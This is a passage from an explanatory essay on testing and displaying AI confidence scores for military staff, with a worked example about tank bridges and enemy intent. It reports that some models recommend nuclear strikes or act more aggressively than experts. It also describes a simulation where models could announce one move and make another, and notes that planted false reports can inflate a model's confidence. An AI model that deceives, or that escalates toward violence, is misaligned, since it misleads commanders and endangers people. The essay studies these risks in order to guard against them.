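The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The share of nuclear threats or strikes averaged 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the share by at most 8 percentage points. The language a model reasons in can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that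 some models recommend a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

A fixed list of options can make a confidence score look better supported than it is. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Token probabilities rescaled over only the original two options would not have shown that preference.

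In earlier work cited by Jensen and colleagues, which simulated a conflict between the United States and China, models' choices could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. The comparison did not measure how well either the models or the experts could judge their own accuracy.

### Why scores are hard to test here

Few questions in this field have answers that a team can grade. Friedman notes that important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and people can disagree about whether an operation succeeded. If a staff can grade only 20 forecasts a year with scores near 80%, its estimate of how often those forecasts are right will have a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction after one year. Collecting 100 such forecasts would take five years, and the provider will have replaced the model by then.

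A model's training data may include the outcomes of old cases used to test it. In 2002, for example, US analysts judged that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. A model that gets this right today may only be repeating its training data. A fair test needs cases whose outcomes never became public, and those are usually classified.

Public tests also leave out the questions that matter most, because the material is classified. A recalibration map fitted on news or exam questions may fail on intelligence reports, just as maps fitted on one subject often failed on another in Afrin and Shihab's tests. The staff therefore has to build its test set on its own secure network.

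An adversary can also deliberately make a tested score wrong. If the adversary changes tactics, the model's past accuracy is no longer a reliable guide to its present accuracy. Planting the same false report in several places can also make a model more confident, because its sources seem to agree. The US directive calls for analysts to consider possible deception when they describe a source, but a score calculated from the model's answers doesn't include that check.

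Simulations produce outcomes that a team can use to grade a model's predictions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each predicted the other side's move before choosing its own, and could announce one action and take another. Comparing such predictions with the opponent's next move would test a model's calibration when judging an adversary. However, this would only measure how well one model predicts another, and a human commander may behave quite differently.

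A team can still check for bad scores when it doesn't know the correct answers. Friedman gave officials opposite versions of the same question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average estimates for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. A team can likewise ask a model whether a force will move by Friday and, in a separate call, whether it will stay where it is until then. If the model gives 70% for moving and 50% for staying, at least one score is wrong. Scores that add up to 100% may still both be wrong.

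Even with accurate scores, an officer with ten minutes can't check every doubtful answer, so the display should list the facts on which the decision depends, with the lowest scores at the top. After a model update, the analyst needs to know why a score has changed, because a rise from 60% to 80% may come from the provider's new version and not from new information about the adversary. Under the US directive, analysts should explain how new information or different reasoning changed a judgment.

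### One staff question in two parts

In a hypothetical example, a staff officer asks an AI assistant which bridges over a river can carry 60-tonne tanks, and whether the opposing commander intends to cross this week. The assistant names two bridges, says the commander intends to cross, and adds "80% confident". That single score covers both a fact the officer can look up and a judgment about the commander's intentions.

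The staff can test the score for the bridges by grading past answers. Suppose the assistant gave 80% to 400 answers about engineer reports, and the staff found that 280 matched the reports. The corrected score is 70%, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. This score covers only whether an answer matches the report. If a bridge has been damaged since the survey, an answer can match the report and still lead the staff to send a tank onto a bridge that won't hold it. Because an error would be so serious, the officer should open the report and confirm its date whatever the score.

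The staff can't yet test a score for the commander's intent, because the force's movements may not show what the commander intended when the score was given. The commander may have decided to cross only that morning, or may have meant to cross and changed the plan after seeing the defences. But the staff can turn part of the question into a forecast it can grade, such as "At least one company will be on the west bank by midnight on Sunday."

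| Part of the question | When the staff can grade it | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridges can carry 60 tonnes? | Now, against the engineer report | "About 7 in 10 answers like this matched the report. Check the report and its date." |
| Will a company be across by midnight on Sunday? | After the deadline | No score; the software stores the model's percentage for later grading |
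| Does the commander intend to cross? | Perhaps never | Evidence for and against, other explanations, and no percentage |

The stored forecasts become useful only once they cover many separate situations, not one river on a hundred days.

The analyst, not the software, then writes the judgment for the commander in the official terms, with likelihood and confidence in separate sentences:

> The opposing force is likely to cross the river by Sunday. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one report of bridging equipment, which could be part of an exercise or a deception.
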